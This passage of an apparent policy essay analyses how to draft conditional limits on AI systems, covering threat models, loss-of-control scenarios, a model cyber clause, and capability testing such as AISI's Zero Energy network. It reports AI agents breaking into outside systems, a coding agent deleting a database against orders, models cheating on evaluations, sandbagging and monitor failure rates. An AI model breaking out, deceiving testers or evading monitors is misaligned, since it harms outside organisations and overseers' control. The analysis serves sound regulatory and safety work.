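1. *Can someone observe the conditions?* The phishing example shows why this needs asking about a particular observer. The model sees one email, while the company that hosts it sees the whole account.
2. *Can someone control them?* Somebody must be able to withhold a tool, close an account or require a person's approval, and the system must not be able to get round them. With an open-weight model, nobody can do this for every copy.
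3. *Would someone notice a breach in time?* The 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay contrasts transport with social media. People can usually trace a crash to a vehicle fairly quickly, but researchers still dispute what harm recommendation algorithms have done.
4. *Can people reverse the harm?* Few serious injuries are reversible for the victim. What matters here is whether stopping the system also stops the damage, and whether society can repair most of what remains.

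Storage rules do well on the first two questions and less well on the others. The deaths at West were irreversible, and the fire gave only minutes of warning, but the damage ended near the edge of the town. Regulators can tolerate some failures of a conditional rule when the damage from each failure is limited.

If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, nobody can enforce a conditional limit. If the problem is with noticing or reversal, the limit may work for years and then fail once, causing unacceptable harm. A fixed limit is then better, provided someone can enforce it. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) compares AI with nuclear weapons, which need enriched uranium that is hard to obtain, and AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. If neither type of limit can contain a hazard, the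 remaining option is to prepare its likely targets.

### Medical advice, software flaws and pathogens

With medical advice, unlike most of the hazards in this debate, the harm comes mainly from a model's mistakes, so a more capable model is usually safer. The capability threshold is therefore a minimum, and a system below it may advise patients only if a clinician checks each answer.

A hospital can observe and control these conditions. It knows who receives the advice and whether a doctor reviews it. If the developer discloses enough, it can also check whether the system suits its patients. Frazier and Reddie describe a model trained mainly on English-language medical literature from North American hospitals, which might become unreliable in rural clinics in sub-Saharan Africa. Errors are harder to notice because the result of a wrong answer can look like the ordinary course of an illness,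 so the hospital has to compare a sample of the advice with what later happened to the patients. Some patients may suffer permanent harm, but the hospital can withdraw the system to prevent further errors. A conditional limit therefore works well for a hospital. It works less well for a public chatbot with millions of users, because the developer cannot see who acts on its advice or what happens to them, and the chatbot can repeat one error many times before anyone connects the cases.

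The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* notes that finding flaws in software is useful to both attackers and defenders. A fixed limit would take the tool away from people who repair power grids and hospital networks. A conditional limit should depend on whose software the system examines, whether the owner has agreed, and whether the system may attack a live target. The company that hosts a model can observe much of this and require customers to prove the rest. It can also cut off access quickly. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks.

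The contractor breach and the attack on Hugging Face show that such control is imperfect. Intruders may also stay hidden for a long time. Owners can patch software and restore files from backups, but they cannot recall stolen secrets. The hazard passes the test on observation and control but only partly on the other two questions, so a conditional limit needs strict supervision of any agent that can reach live systems. The limit may also not hold for long. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in the 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay that restricting access might help in the short run, but they note that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. On that estimate, the limit gives defenders a few months' head start, which is worth having only if schools, hospitals and small agencies get help using it.

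Conditional limits work worst for help with pathogens, because a developer can check a customer's identity and employer but cannot see what happens in a laboratory. The first sign of a breach may be an outbreak, and a contagious pathogen would keep spreading after the developer closed the account. The most dangerous assistance, such as guiding an untrained person through making a pathogen that could start a pandemic, therefore needs a fixed limit. That limit has to be narrow, because a broad one would rule out most of biology, as Narayanan and Kapoor warned. Ordinary laboratory questions can stay under conditional rules or have no restrictions.

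Refusal training would not satisfy the fixed limit, because it leaves the capability in place. The developer would have to keep the knowledge out of the model or remove it afterwards. Even that may not be enough if the developer has a second model. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a powerful agent with no dangerous biological data and a weaker model that has some. Each might pass a test alone, but together they could pose a serious risk. A fixed limit on pathogens should therefore apply to what a developer's systems can do in combination.

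Kapoor and Narayanan would focus instead on screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, since an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. These measures deserve support under any view because they also work against attackers who don't use AI. But they are still conditions, and one supplier that fails to screen its orders can defeat them.

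## Stating the hazard and the conditions that produce it

After choosing a conditional limit, a drafter writes its "if" part, which states the capability and the deployment conditions that together trigger the restriction. The best starting point is a threat model, which describes a harm, who or what causes it, and the steps that lead to it. For each step, the drafter asks what the model must be able to do and what its surroundings must supply.

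Suppose the harm is an AI agent breaking into another organisation's computers while working on a legitimate task, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

| Step | What the model must be able to do | What the surroundings must supply |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes on a task that a break-in would help with | Pursue a goal through many actions | A task, computing power and hours of running time |
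| It reaches the target | Get round network restrictions, if there are any | An internet connection, or a flaw in the barrier meant to block one |
| It gets in | Find and exploit a weakness | A program for running code, and a target with a weakness |
| It stays in | Avoid notice, or act faster than people respond | Little or no supervision |
| It steals or damages something | Recognise what is valuable | Valuable data or controls within reach |

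This route requires all five steps, so reliably blocking any one of them closes it. But there are other routes. A criminal could ask the same model for attack code in a chat window and run it by hand, and cutting off the model's internet connection would not prevent that. A drafter should therefore put "and" between the steps of one route, and either put "or" between separate routes or give each route its own clause.

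At the second step, the model's own skill can make up for something its surroundings don't provide, so the condition for that step should cover reachable capabilities as well as contextual ones.

A full list of permissions can be long, and most are harmless. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026) proposes finding the ones that matter by working backwards from a model's mistakes. In its example, an AI assistant at a US intelligence agency holds 11 pages of handwritten notes from a top-secret briefing. Only some lines have classification markings. An analyst cleared only for secret material asks for a summary. The assistant should leave out the unmarked lines, propose markings for them and ask a human classifier to check. It could instead make the mistake of marking them all top secret, marking them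 all unclassified, or putting them in the summary as they are.

The paper lists ten permissions that the assistant would plausibly need to carry out the three wrong answers. Removing two of them, permission to edit the notes to add markings and permission to summarise unmarked lines, blocks all three wrong answers and still allows the right one. Security engineers call this approach least privilege. The method finds only the mistakes that the test questions bring out, so it can supplement but not replace a threat model.

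### The Loss of Control Playbook

The focus on affordances and permissions comes from *The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in advanced AI. Loss of control broadly means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The researchers reviewed 130 publications and extracted 12 scenarios specific enough for them to estimate the economic damage.

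The playbook divides failures of control into three degrees. A "deviation" does limited harm and people can easily contain it, as when a coding agent deleted a database after its user had told it not to change anything. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and containing it may be very costly. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, and the main example is human extinction. The playbook's recommendations are for the bounded and strict degrees.

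For these hazards, nobody can yet fill in the middle column of a table like the one above. Experts disagree about which capabilities a system would need and what those capabilities consist of, for example whether a system that survives on its own must be able to copy itself. They also haven't agreed on the level at which any of these capabilities becomes dangerous. In 2025, Anthropic based a threshold for AI research on automating the work of an entry-level researcher, while Google DeepMind based one on a substantial acceleration of AI progress. Several moderate capabilities might also be dangerous in combination, which separate thresholds would miss.

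Stix and colleagues concentrate on three factors outside the model: deployment context, affordances and permissions. They use "deployment context" to mean only the environment and the use case, so the term is narrower than "deployment conditions". An army might use AI to transcribe old documents in an archive or as part of a system that selects targets. The environment is military in both cases, but only the targeting system is a high-stakes deployment. It may be no more likely to malfunction than the archive tool, but its malfunctions could kill people. A clause that applied to "military use" would treat the two alike, so a drafter has to specify the use case as well as the environment.

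The playbook gives two markers of a high-stakes context. People can reasonably expect a malfunction there to have severe effects, and the setting has features, such as complexity and little time to respond, that let one failure set off others. It proposes critical infrastructure, the military and AI research as examples. It would in effect set a fixed limit by ruling out a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits. The markers are a sensible guide to where to look, but they don't set a cutoff, and the playbook lists the choice of metrics for "high-stakes" as an open question.

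The advice on affordances and permissions is easier to apply. In a worked example, a user wants an AI system to summarise and answer email, and proposes to give it access to the internet, a calendar and the computer's files, along with permission to read, send and delete messages and download attachments. The system doesn't need the internet to write replies. It doesn't need to delete messages either, because it can archive them where the user can recover them. Access to every file would let it attach a confidential document to an email, so the user could restrict it to one folder or approve each message before it goes out. The calendar only needs to show which hours are free. The user should review this access again after switching to a more capable model or starting to use the inbox for more confidential matters.

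### Restricting access without measuring capability

A rule based only on deployment conditions would leave out capability, so it would be as imprecise as a ban on any AI with access to a power network. It could also be too lax, because restrictions that are adequate for an email assistant with limited capabilities might fail for one that could persuade its user to grant it internet access.

Stix and colleagues accept part of this objection. They call their approach complementary to work on capabilities, and in their checklist they ask what behaviour each affordance would unlock "given the AI system capabilities". They also expect the protection to weaken as systems become more capable and as businesses and governments have growing incentives to loosen the restrictions.

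*A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026), a later work from Apollo Research, adds capability back to the conditions, alongside setting and propensity. It covers a highly capable system that a company uses for AI research and that is misaligned (it has goals its developer did not intend) and inclined to scheme (to pursue those goals covertly). The threat map defines "highly capable" only as capable enough to automate at least part of AI research.

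Restricting access without a capability threshold makes sense for loss of control, because nobody can yet say where the threshold should be and removing an unnecessary permission has little downside. The case is much weaker for hacking, where testers can measure what a model does, and restrictions that ignored capability would needlessly burden harmless systems.

### A threshold for capability and use

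Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists its thresholds in a column headed "Capability or usage threshold". Most of them depend on what a model can do, such as help someone make a biological weapon, but the one for "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" also depends on how people use the system.

The row covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have wide access to sensitive assets and some ability to act alone and conceal what they are doing. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage with lasting effects on the odds of a global catastrophe. Readers could disagree about how to interpret almost every term in this description.

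| Wording | Type of term | Two possible readings |
|---|---|---|
| "highly relied on" | Condition | The system writes most of the company's code, or staff could not work without it |
| "extensive access to sensitive assets" | Condition | It can read the weights of other models, or it can change them |
| "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation" | Capability | It can finish a day's work alone, or it can pursue a goal for weeks |
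| "subterfuge" | Capability | It can deceive a tester once, or it can evade the company's monitoring for months |
| "plausible" | Probability | One chance in ten, or one in a thousand |
| "substantially higher odds" | Severity | The risk of catastrophe doubles, or it rises by a tenth |

The row is partly a risk threshold because it includes terms for probability and severity. An assessor who knew every fact about capability and use would still have to estimate how likely sabotage was and how severe it would be.

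Other parts of the row are well drafted. The row covers what the systems could do "if directed toward this goal", so precautions can begin without proof that a system is inclined to sabotage. Evidence about inclination comes later, in the developer's case that its systems are safe. According to the row, the threat is likely to arise first inside large AI companies, where a system could influence the training of its successors or the evidence about their safety. A model could therefore cross this threshold before any customer had used it.

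The vagueness would matter more if crossing the threshold triggered a ban. The policy instead recommends that a developer whose systems cross it make a strong argument that the systems will not carry out such sabotage. While the risk is only just plausible, that argument can be fairly simple and rest on what the systems cannot do. Anthropic also states that AI is developing too quickly for it to specify the deciding tests in detail in advance. That is a reasonable defence of loose wording in a voluntary policy, but it would not be enough in a law that a regulator had to enforce against an unwilling company.

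Readers disagree about what the threat includes. In April 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of seriously harmful misaligned actions by its Claude Mythos Preview model as very low. In August, it raised its estimate for high-stakes misalignment to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August assessment, the blogger thezvi objects that the company's threat model covers intentional harm but excludes honest mistakes and careless code. Thezvi considers the events at OpenAI that led to the Hugging Face attack to be misalignment in a high-stakes setting, even though most of the harm, including damage to the training process, was incidental.

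### A checklist of conditions

A drafter can avoid much of this disagreement by turning each condition into a question that has a factual answer.

| Condition | Question |
|---|---|
| Users | Who can use the system, and has anyone verified their identity? |
| Tools | Which networks, programs and other AI models can it use, or could it obtain? |
| Permissions | What may it read, change, send, buy or delete? |
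| Autonomy | How long can it run, and how many actions can it take, before a person must approve something? |
| Copies | How many copies can run at once, and can they share what they find? |
| Sensitive assets | Which secrets, controls or funds can it reach, and could anyone restore them? |
| Supervision | Who or what checks its actions, and how quickly can they stop it? |
| Defenders | How well protected are the likely targets, and would they notice an attack? |

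A clause has to identify a model's configuration and the people who can use it, because the model's name is not enough to establish either. In 2026, Anthropic released a single model in two configurations with different safeguards, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic, 2026).

The answers also have to describe the access a system really has, which may not be the access its operator intended. An entry reading "internet access: none" is weak evidence unless someone has tested it by trying to reach the internet from inside the system. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which the models had broken into real outside systems. The search had missed a further set of transcripts of tests with internet access, which contained a fourth incident.

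Autonomy matters because a system that runs for longer can make more attempts. In late 2025, OpenAI warned that models able to work alone for longer were making brute-force attacks, which rely on trying many possibilities, feasible. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI's models' scores on a hacking exercise rose from 27% to 76% between August and November 2025.

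Running more copies has a similar effect. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a success rate of 0.5%, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 500 independent attempts have a 92% chance of at least one success. Identical copies tend to make the same mistakes, so their chance would be lower. Even so, a test of one copy can badly understate what a large group can do.

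How well the targets are defended is the hardest condition to write into a clause, because a developer rarely knows who the targets will be. It is usually better to put this condition in the capability test, by requiring the model to break into a network with a stated standard of protection.

### A clause for cyber capability

A first attempt at a clause for the break-in described earlier might read:

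> No company may release an advanced model with dangerous hacking skills and a web browser into a sensitive setting without adequate supervision.

The clause is too vague to check. It gives no tests for "advanced", "dangerous", "sensitive" or "adequate", so a company and a regulator could assess the same system in good faith and reach opposite conclusions.

It is also too narrow, because a company could escape it with small changes. The company could replace the browser with a command line, which gives an agent at least as much reach. It could give the browser to a second, weaker model that takes instructions from the first. It could also call the release a trial, or use the model only internally.

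Applying a rule only at release is a particularly serious mistake. Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the "High" threshold needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, but a model at the "Critical" threshold needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to deploy it. This distinction mattered in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited both Astra and the Hugging Face incident as reasons to strengthen safeguards at every stage of training. By then the company was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

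A better clause is longer. The numbers here are placeholders for a regulator to set.

1. *Systems.* This clause covers any AI system that has broken into a network on List A without human help, in a test without safeguards and with the tools and computing budget on List B. Until someone has run that test, it also covers every system built on a model from a developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI development. A "system" includes the model, its instructions and tools, all copies working on the same task, and any other model it can call on.
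2. *Access condition.* The system can send data to a computer whose owner has not agreed in writing to its work there, or could gain that ability from the access it has. The operator must assume that it could, unless an equally capable system has spent 100 hours trying to get past the same restrictions and failed.
3. *Supervision condition.* The system can send such data before a named person has approved it or a separate monitor has checked it. Approval does not count if the person approves more than 60 actions an hour. A monitor does not count unless it has stopped every attack in a test of at least 1,000 attacks within the past 90 days.
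4. *Restriction.* Nobody may run the system, for customers, for staff or in testing, while both conditions hold. An operator who finds that they hold must stop every copy within 15 minutes.
5. *Review.* The operator must check both conditions every 90 days, and before any change to the model, instructions, tools, permissions, users or number of copies.

The changes that avoided the first draft's restriction do not avoid this one. The access condition covers any means of sending data, the definition of a system includes a second model, and the restriction applies to internal use and testing. An untested model from a large developer counts as dangerous, so the developer gains nothing by not testing. The review paragraph follows an argument in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, which calls for staged deployment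 and repeated authorisation because tests before deployment cannot be the main safeguard.

The clause gives reasonable results in particular cases. Before running the agents that attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI would have had to test whether they could get out, or supervise every connection they might make. A security firm could let a covered system attack a customer's network without supervision if the customer had agreed and the system could not reach anyone else's network. An ordinary browsing agent could still visit websites if a monitor checked its requests first.

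The clause would not apply to a power company's agent that sent commands only to the company's own substations, because the owner has agreed to the work. It also does not cover a criminal who copies attack code from a chat window. The first danger needs a clause about a different capability, and the second needs a separate clause with a condition about users.

The supervision condition is weaker than it looks. If a monitor stops 1,000 attacks out of 1,000, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a group of agents making 500 independent attempts would have a 78% chance of getting at least one past the monitor. Operators who run many copies therefore need a longer test or a second barrier. The phrase "equally capable" is also open to some dispute, although much less than "adequate" was.

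Precise wording creates another problem, because a company can change the thresholds it writes. If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, thezvi expects the developer to change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. A sixth paragraph could therefore prevent anyone from relaxing the clause for a system it already covers.

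## Measuring capability under the stated conditions

The clause for cyber capability covers any system that has broken into a network on "List A" with the tools and computing budget on "List B", so which systems it covers depends largely on what a regulator puts on those lists. A tester who allows a single short attempt may record a failure, while another who gives the same model twenty times the computing power may record a success. To make their results comparable, the clause has to specify which tools the model gets, how much computing power it may use per attempt, whether its safeguards are on, how much a person may help, and how many attempts count. It also has to specify whether to test under the conditions in which people use the model today or the worst plausible conditions.

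### Capability within a budget

One proposal defines a capability as any behaviour that an actor with less than a set budget could get from a system, with unrestricted access to it and the freedom to connect it to other software. Suppose a filter stops a hosted model from writing defamatory poems. The model still has that capability under this definition, because anyone with unrestricted access could remove the filter cheaply. The right budget depends on what likely attackers would pay. A fraudster might spend a few thousand dollars and an intelligence service many millions.

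The budget sets a dollar amount for the "adequate resources" that a capability test should supply. Together with the price of each attempt, it also determines how many attempts the model can make. The formula given earlier for many copies also applies to repeated, independent attempts. At $168 per attempt, $10,000 buys 59 attempts, and a model that succeeded 5% of the time would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

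No tester can try everything the budget could buy, since an attacker could spend it on computing, better scaffolding or further training. A test therefore gives only a lower bound on the model's capability. The proposal addresses this partly through incentives. A regulator could pay bounties to auditors who bring out a capability, and fine a developer that released a model without precautions if the model later turned out to be over the threshold. Falling prices can also push a model over a budget-based threshold without any change to its weights, so a clause should specify when someone must redo the calculation.

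### The Zero Energy test

The $168 figure comes from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

The network, called Zero Energy, imitates that of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI built it with SpecterOps, a US security company, and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK authority on cyber defence, helped review its security design. Unlike earlier AISI test networks, Zero Energy had no planted attack route. The models began with a connection to the network but no login details,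 and had to gain administrator control of the Windows systems in its research section.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

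Twelve successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, at 95% confidence, which would still be enough for an attacker. The test conditions need more attention than this uncertainty, because the models ran without their cyber safeguards, nobody defended the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

### Tools and computing power

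AISI gave the models an ordinary security tester's computer with no internet connection. Working offline may have made the task harder because the models could not look up documentation or download software. They did build and repair some tools themselves.

Testing an agent with internet access can put outsiders at risk. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an earlier cyber challenge, which AISI ran 122 times with open internet access and some safety filters off. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Testers can reduce this risk by putting copies of websites and software libraries inside the test network. Experiments that change only the tools seem to be rare, so nobody can reliably adjust a score to account for a missing tool. If a clause covers systems that can search the web, the tester therefore has to supply web search or a good imitation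 of it.

Computing power is easier to study because testers can raise it in steps. They count it in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can finish 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14. An older test network, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

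Low token limits used to matter less because many models soon stopped making progress even when they had tokens left. AISI, working with the security firm Irregular, found that this had begun to change in November 2025, and that recent models could benefit from budgets 10 to 50 times larger. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. With a limit of 50 million, at least half of its runs would probably have counted as failures.

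Extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. On a healthcare benchmark, the scores of every model that AISI tested levelled off within the usual token budget. A tester can plot the score against the token budget and stop once the curve is flat. If the score is still rising when the money runs out, it is a lower bound on the model's capability.

A larger inference budget can also make up for a smaller model. According to MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs roughly 25 times as much inference compute to reach the same performance. It needs even more on long, hard tasks. Still, a small model that fails a test at one budget may pass at a larger one that a determined attacker could easily afford.

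### Safeguards

The capability test should leave safeguards out, as AISI's did, but switching off the filters may not be enough, because refusal training remains. A tester who counts a refusal as a failure is measuring whether the model will answer instead of whether it can. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, scored refusals as zero when they tested models alone on one set of virology problems, so a model that could have answered but refused would have looked incapable. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, suggest that testers checking for potential misuse may need more access than the public has, including versions of a model without safety training and the ability to train it further.

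A second test, with the safeguards on, can show how much protection they add, and its result belongs with the deployment conditions. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, people with little biology experience used commercial models to work on hard biology problems, and 89.6% of them reported little difficulty in getting information that could also serve harmful purposes. The developers may not have meant to block all of that information, but a regulator should want better evidence than the presence of safeguards before accepting that a deployment condition does not hold.

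### Human help

An expert may help a model get past its mistakes, or a novice may rely on it for knowledge they lack. The Zero Energy test measured neither effect because the models worked alone. The evidence on novices is better in biology.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance in a real laboratory on tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading models without safety classifiers (filters that detect dangerous requests). Of the 77 people with models, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) without.

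So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a substantial effect in either direction. Pooling the results of all the tasks, the researchers estimated that access to models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further before they stopped. For example, 69% of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of people without them, although this difference could have been due to chance.

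The effect was much larger on computer-based tasks. Zhang and colleagues gave novices up to 13 hours for the longest problems and found that those who could use models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with models outscored experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores.

The models in the two studies came from roughly the same period, so most of the gap probably comes from the tasks. A model can give written answers, but a person still has to do the lab work by hand. The studies also differed in their participants and scoring, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much manual skill matters. It does mean that a clause about making a pathogen should not rely on written problems alone.

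However, laboratory trials are too slow for regulators to use them to clear every new model. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, about six months after the last session, and developers have since released more capable models than the ones tested. Regulators could run such trials occasionally to learn how well cheaper tests predict laboratory success, and use the cheaper tests in between.

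Human help can also lower a score. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, apparently because the novices did not know how to use them well. A tester who wants to know what a model can do should test it alone, with a novice, and with an expert, and use the highest score.

### Repeated attempts

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts in AISI's tests. If its true success rate was 30%, a tester who allowed only one attempt would have had a 70% chance of recording a failure, and a tester who allowed three would still have had a 34% chance of recording only failures.

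Evaluators often report the results of repeated attempts as "pass@k", which *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* defines as the proportion of tasks that a model solves at least once in k runs. The right k depends on how a failed attempt affects the attacker. Someone testing attack code on their own computer can retry many times. On a live network, the first failure may alert the defenders, and a failed laboratory experiment uses up materials and weeks of work.

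*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) set relatively generous limits, letting models submit up to 999 answers in a single run with total budgets of 5 million to 30 million tokens. Those limits are reasonable for a threat in which wrong answers carry no penalty, but they would exaggerate the danger from a model that gets one chance.

Several short attempts cannot always replace a long one. Ten attempts of 5 million tokens each use 50 million in total, but none of them would have reached the 30 million that models needed to finish The Last Ones. A clause should state both the number of attempts and the token budget for each.

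### Present conditions and the worst plausible ones

Tests under present conditions measure what users can do now, but the results go out of date quickly. Customers attach new tools, tokens get cheaper, other developers catch up, and someone may steal the weights. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects open-weight models to match Astra's cyber capabilities during 2027, according to Help Net Security. He bases this on an AISI estimate that open-weight models are four to six months behind the leading models.

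It makes sense to measure a capability under the worst plausible conditions, then check the actual deployment conditions. What counts as plausible depends partly on the time until the next test. For a hosted model tested every six months, the worst case might be a well-funded thief who steals the weights tomorrow and spends six months improving the scaffolding. Testers need to consider a longer period for an open-weight model, because its developer cannot recall the copies.

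Such a test will classify some models as dangerous even though none of their current users could do much harm with them. This mistake does less damage under a conditional threshold than under an ordinary one, because harmless deployments stay unrestricted.

### From the test network to a defended one

Zero Energy had strong passive defences, including encrypted internal traffic and automated protection on its computers. It still differed from a well-defended company network in ways that affect how to read the result.

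| Condition | In the test | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Off | Easier than for a public user |
| Starting access | More than AISI intended, but no login details | Easier |
| Defenders | No person or AI responding to the attack | Easier |
| Windows security | One set of protections off, and no updates from September 2026 or later | Easier |
| Size and design | Small, with no cloud services, real users or old systems | Unclear |
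| Internet | Off | Harder |
| Human help | None | Harder |

The absence of defenders probably matters most. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours, which would give a security team a long time to notice something odd and disconnect a computer, though it is unknown whether a team would notice. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported Haigh's warning that the test is neither proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation nor evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

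But many organisations lack a capable security team. Haigh also observed that the test network may be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

The setup error also limits what the result shows. AISI describes the models' starting position as one of "assumed compromise", in which an attacker already has a foothold. The test therefore shows what the models can do after getting past the outer barrier, but not how often they would get past it. Mathur reports that AISI plans to test one starting position outside the network and one inside in the next version.

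AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026). That is fair with respect to computing power, scaffolding and human help, all of which an attacker could add, but the findings are not a floor for attacks that start outside the network, because the models got part of the way in by accident.

Zero Energy could still go on List A, since that part of the clause requires a demonstrated ability, not a forecast of real attacks. Its entry should specify the starting position and whether anyone defends the network. Otherwise two testers could use the same network and get results that mean different things.

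### Failed tests and misleading successes

One genuine success proves a capability, but a failure has several possible explanations. Even ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence.

According to Barnett and Thiergart, a developer that treats a model's failure on a test as evidence of safety must assume that its testers have thought of every relevant route to harm and have brought out the model's full ability. It must also assume that any system able to do the dangerous task could do the test task, so that failing the test task rules out the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people. They see no current way to justify them for systems acting on their own, which may find routes that no human would consider. They want regulators to require developers to publish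 and defend their assumptions, and to halt development if the defence is inadequate.

Successes need checking too. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the answer in a badly protected file has not shown that it could break into the target. Faults in the test software can also raise or lower a score, so testers need to read the transcripts (step-by-step records of what the model did) before they accept a result.

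A model might also fail deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. To do so, it would have to recognise that it was being tested, and an AISI experiment suggests that this is difficult to hide from a model. In April 2026, AISI reported that it had put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment and tried to conceal where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

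OpenClaw's discovery removes one obstacle to sandbagging, though it is not evidence of sandbagging. AISI has also used a staged contest to test ten methods of detecting sandbagging. Testers can compare a model's score with its performance on similar everyday work, or train it on a few correct solutions and see whether its score jumps, but neither check can prove that the model is performing at its full ability.

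When testers assess supervision, a model that suspects it is being tested may behave well, leaving the monitor with nothing to catch. Testers can avoid this problem by instructing the model to evade the monitor, instead of waiting to see whether it tries.

### Safety margins

With a safety margin, precautions start at a measured capability below the dangerous level. The margin allows for abilities the test missed and for progress before the next test.

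Suppose a regulator considers models dangerous once they can complete 80% of cyber tasks that take an expert 40 hours, but testers can use only 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI's results suggest that the time horizon would be about seven times longer with 50 million tokens, so the limit for the test has to drop to 40/7, or about 5.7 hours. If the next test is six months away, the limit has to be lower still. AISI estimated that the horizons of the leading models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate they would grow by a factor of about 2.4 in six months, which lowers the limit to about 2.4 hours.

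With 50 million tokens per task, the testers would need only the second allowance, and the limit could be 16.5 hours. Perhaps it should be lower, at about 10 hours, because AISI found that recent progress was about 60% faster with the larger budget. Testing with the larger budget still allows a much smaller margin, so a developer that pays for more thorough testing can avoid unnecessary precautions.

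A margin gives warning only if capability grows gradually enough for someone to notice. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and GPT-6 Astra always did, so a rule that took effect at a 20% success rate would have given no warning. Partial progress can give an earlier signal. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in AISI's comparison, averaged 16. Barnett and Thiergart caution that nobody can predict how large the gap between the warning signs and the dangerous capability will be, or whether there will be one.

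A regulator can also build a margin into the burden of proof, as the cyber clause does by covering large developers' models until someone has tested them. OpenAI did much the same voluntarily with Astra, when it could not rule out the Critical level. Whichever method a drafter uses, the margin should be explicit and appear in one place. If a rule combines an unrealistically weak test network, an unrealistically large budget and a halved limit, nobody will know how cautious it is.

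## Setting the level and grading it

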